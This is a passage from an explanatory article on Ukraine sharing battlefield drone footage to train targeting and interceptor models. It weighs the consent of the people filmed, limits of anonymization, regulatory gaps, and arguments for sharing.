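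The ministry could give buyers much of what they need without releasing any footage. It could publish its labeling rules, the number of frames in each class and season, and the share of labels that a second annotator checked.

### The people in the footage

The videos show soldiers jumping aside and drivers swerving as drones attack them, according to UNITED24 Media. Some of these people died moments later. Alpert objects that they never consented to becoming training material.

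Consent is a difficult standard to apply in war. Armies have always studied their enemies, and a pilot cannot ask permission of a soldier under attack. Lack of consent is a stronger objection when the people recorded are civilians, or when the recordings are used for purposes unrelated to the war. A soldier may have to accept that the enemy will study how he moves, but it is much harder to justify using recordings of him, or of a villager on the same road, to train railway security systems.

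Anonymization gives the people in the videos only limited protection. Livingstone reports that the anonymization and the delay are meant to avoid endangering personnel who are still fighting, which mainly means Ukrainians. Removing names and coordinates would do that, but a family could still recognize a man's last moments. The locked platform gives the people in the videos some protection by keeping the footage from circulating. A collection that a company sells has that protection only if the company's contracts require it.

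Few rules fit this trade. RUSI's *From Drones to Data*, a 2025 commentary by Joana de Deus Pereira, examined two international codes for private military companies, the Montreux Document and the industry's own code of conduct. It found that both were designed for physical security and did not directly address brokering drone data or training models on it. That leaves general export-control and data-protection rules. But under the locked arrangement, the footage stays in the country and only a model leaves, so rules about transferring data may not apply.

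Ukraine's ministry lists eligibility criteria for Avengers Labs that exclude companies with Russian owners or businesses, companies under sanctions, and companies operating in occupied territory. None of these criteria covers what a model will do or who can buy it later, though the full terms in Resolution No. 310 might address these questions.

Alpert calls the economics of the trade extractive and argues that the states and companies that benefit should help regulate it, because a country fighting for its existence should not have to do so alone. RUSI's commentary warns that long wars become more valuable to investors because they yield richer data. That may describe some investors' incentives, but it is not evidence that anyone has prolonged the war to get footage.

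### The case for sharing

Ukraine's government calls the arrangement a win for both sides because Ukraine has the data and its allies have more of the tools. Ukraine cannot match Russia in shells and missiles, and it wants computer vision on every drone at the front as soon as possible. Its own companies would take longer to do this alone. Prime Minister Yuliia Svyrydenko said in March that training on the platform would speed up autonomous systems for the front, according to Interfax-Ukraine. The sharing also gives allies a practical reason to keep supporting Ukraine.

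Haye Kesteloo of DroneXL argues that machine targeting will spread whether or not Britain signs the agreement, so it is better for accountable armies with rules of engagement to have good data. Russia's platform supports the claim that machine targeting will spread anyway. Whether it is better for accountable armies to have the data depends on what they do with the models, and the British agreement, as announced, sets no public limits on that.

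Interceptor drones offer the clearest benefit so far. Ukraine's ministry says they already destroy Shaheds autonomously and that one company has automated 95% of the process. The ministry gives no interception rate, but a better model for these drones would save lives in Ukrainian cities at little risk to anyone else.

Steckler and Winter-Levy note that a single center in the ministry controls access to the data. That center could require every licensee to report the errors its models make in use, including where and under what conditions. Ukraine would learn how models trained on its data perform in places its own drones never fly, and each partner could learn from the others' mistakes. The criteria listed so far do not include this requirement.
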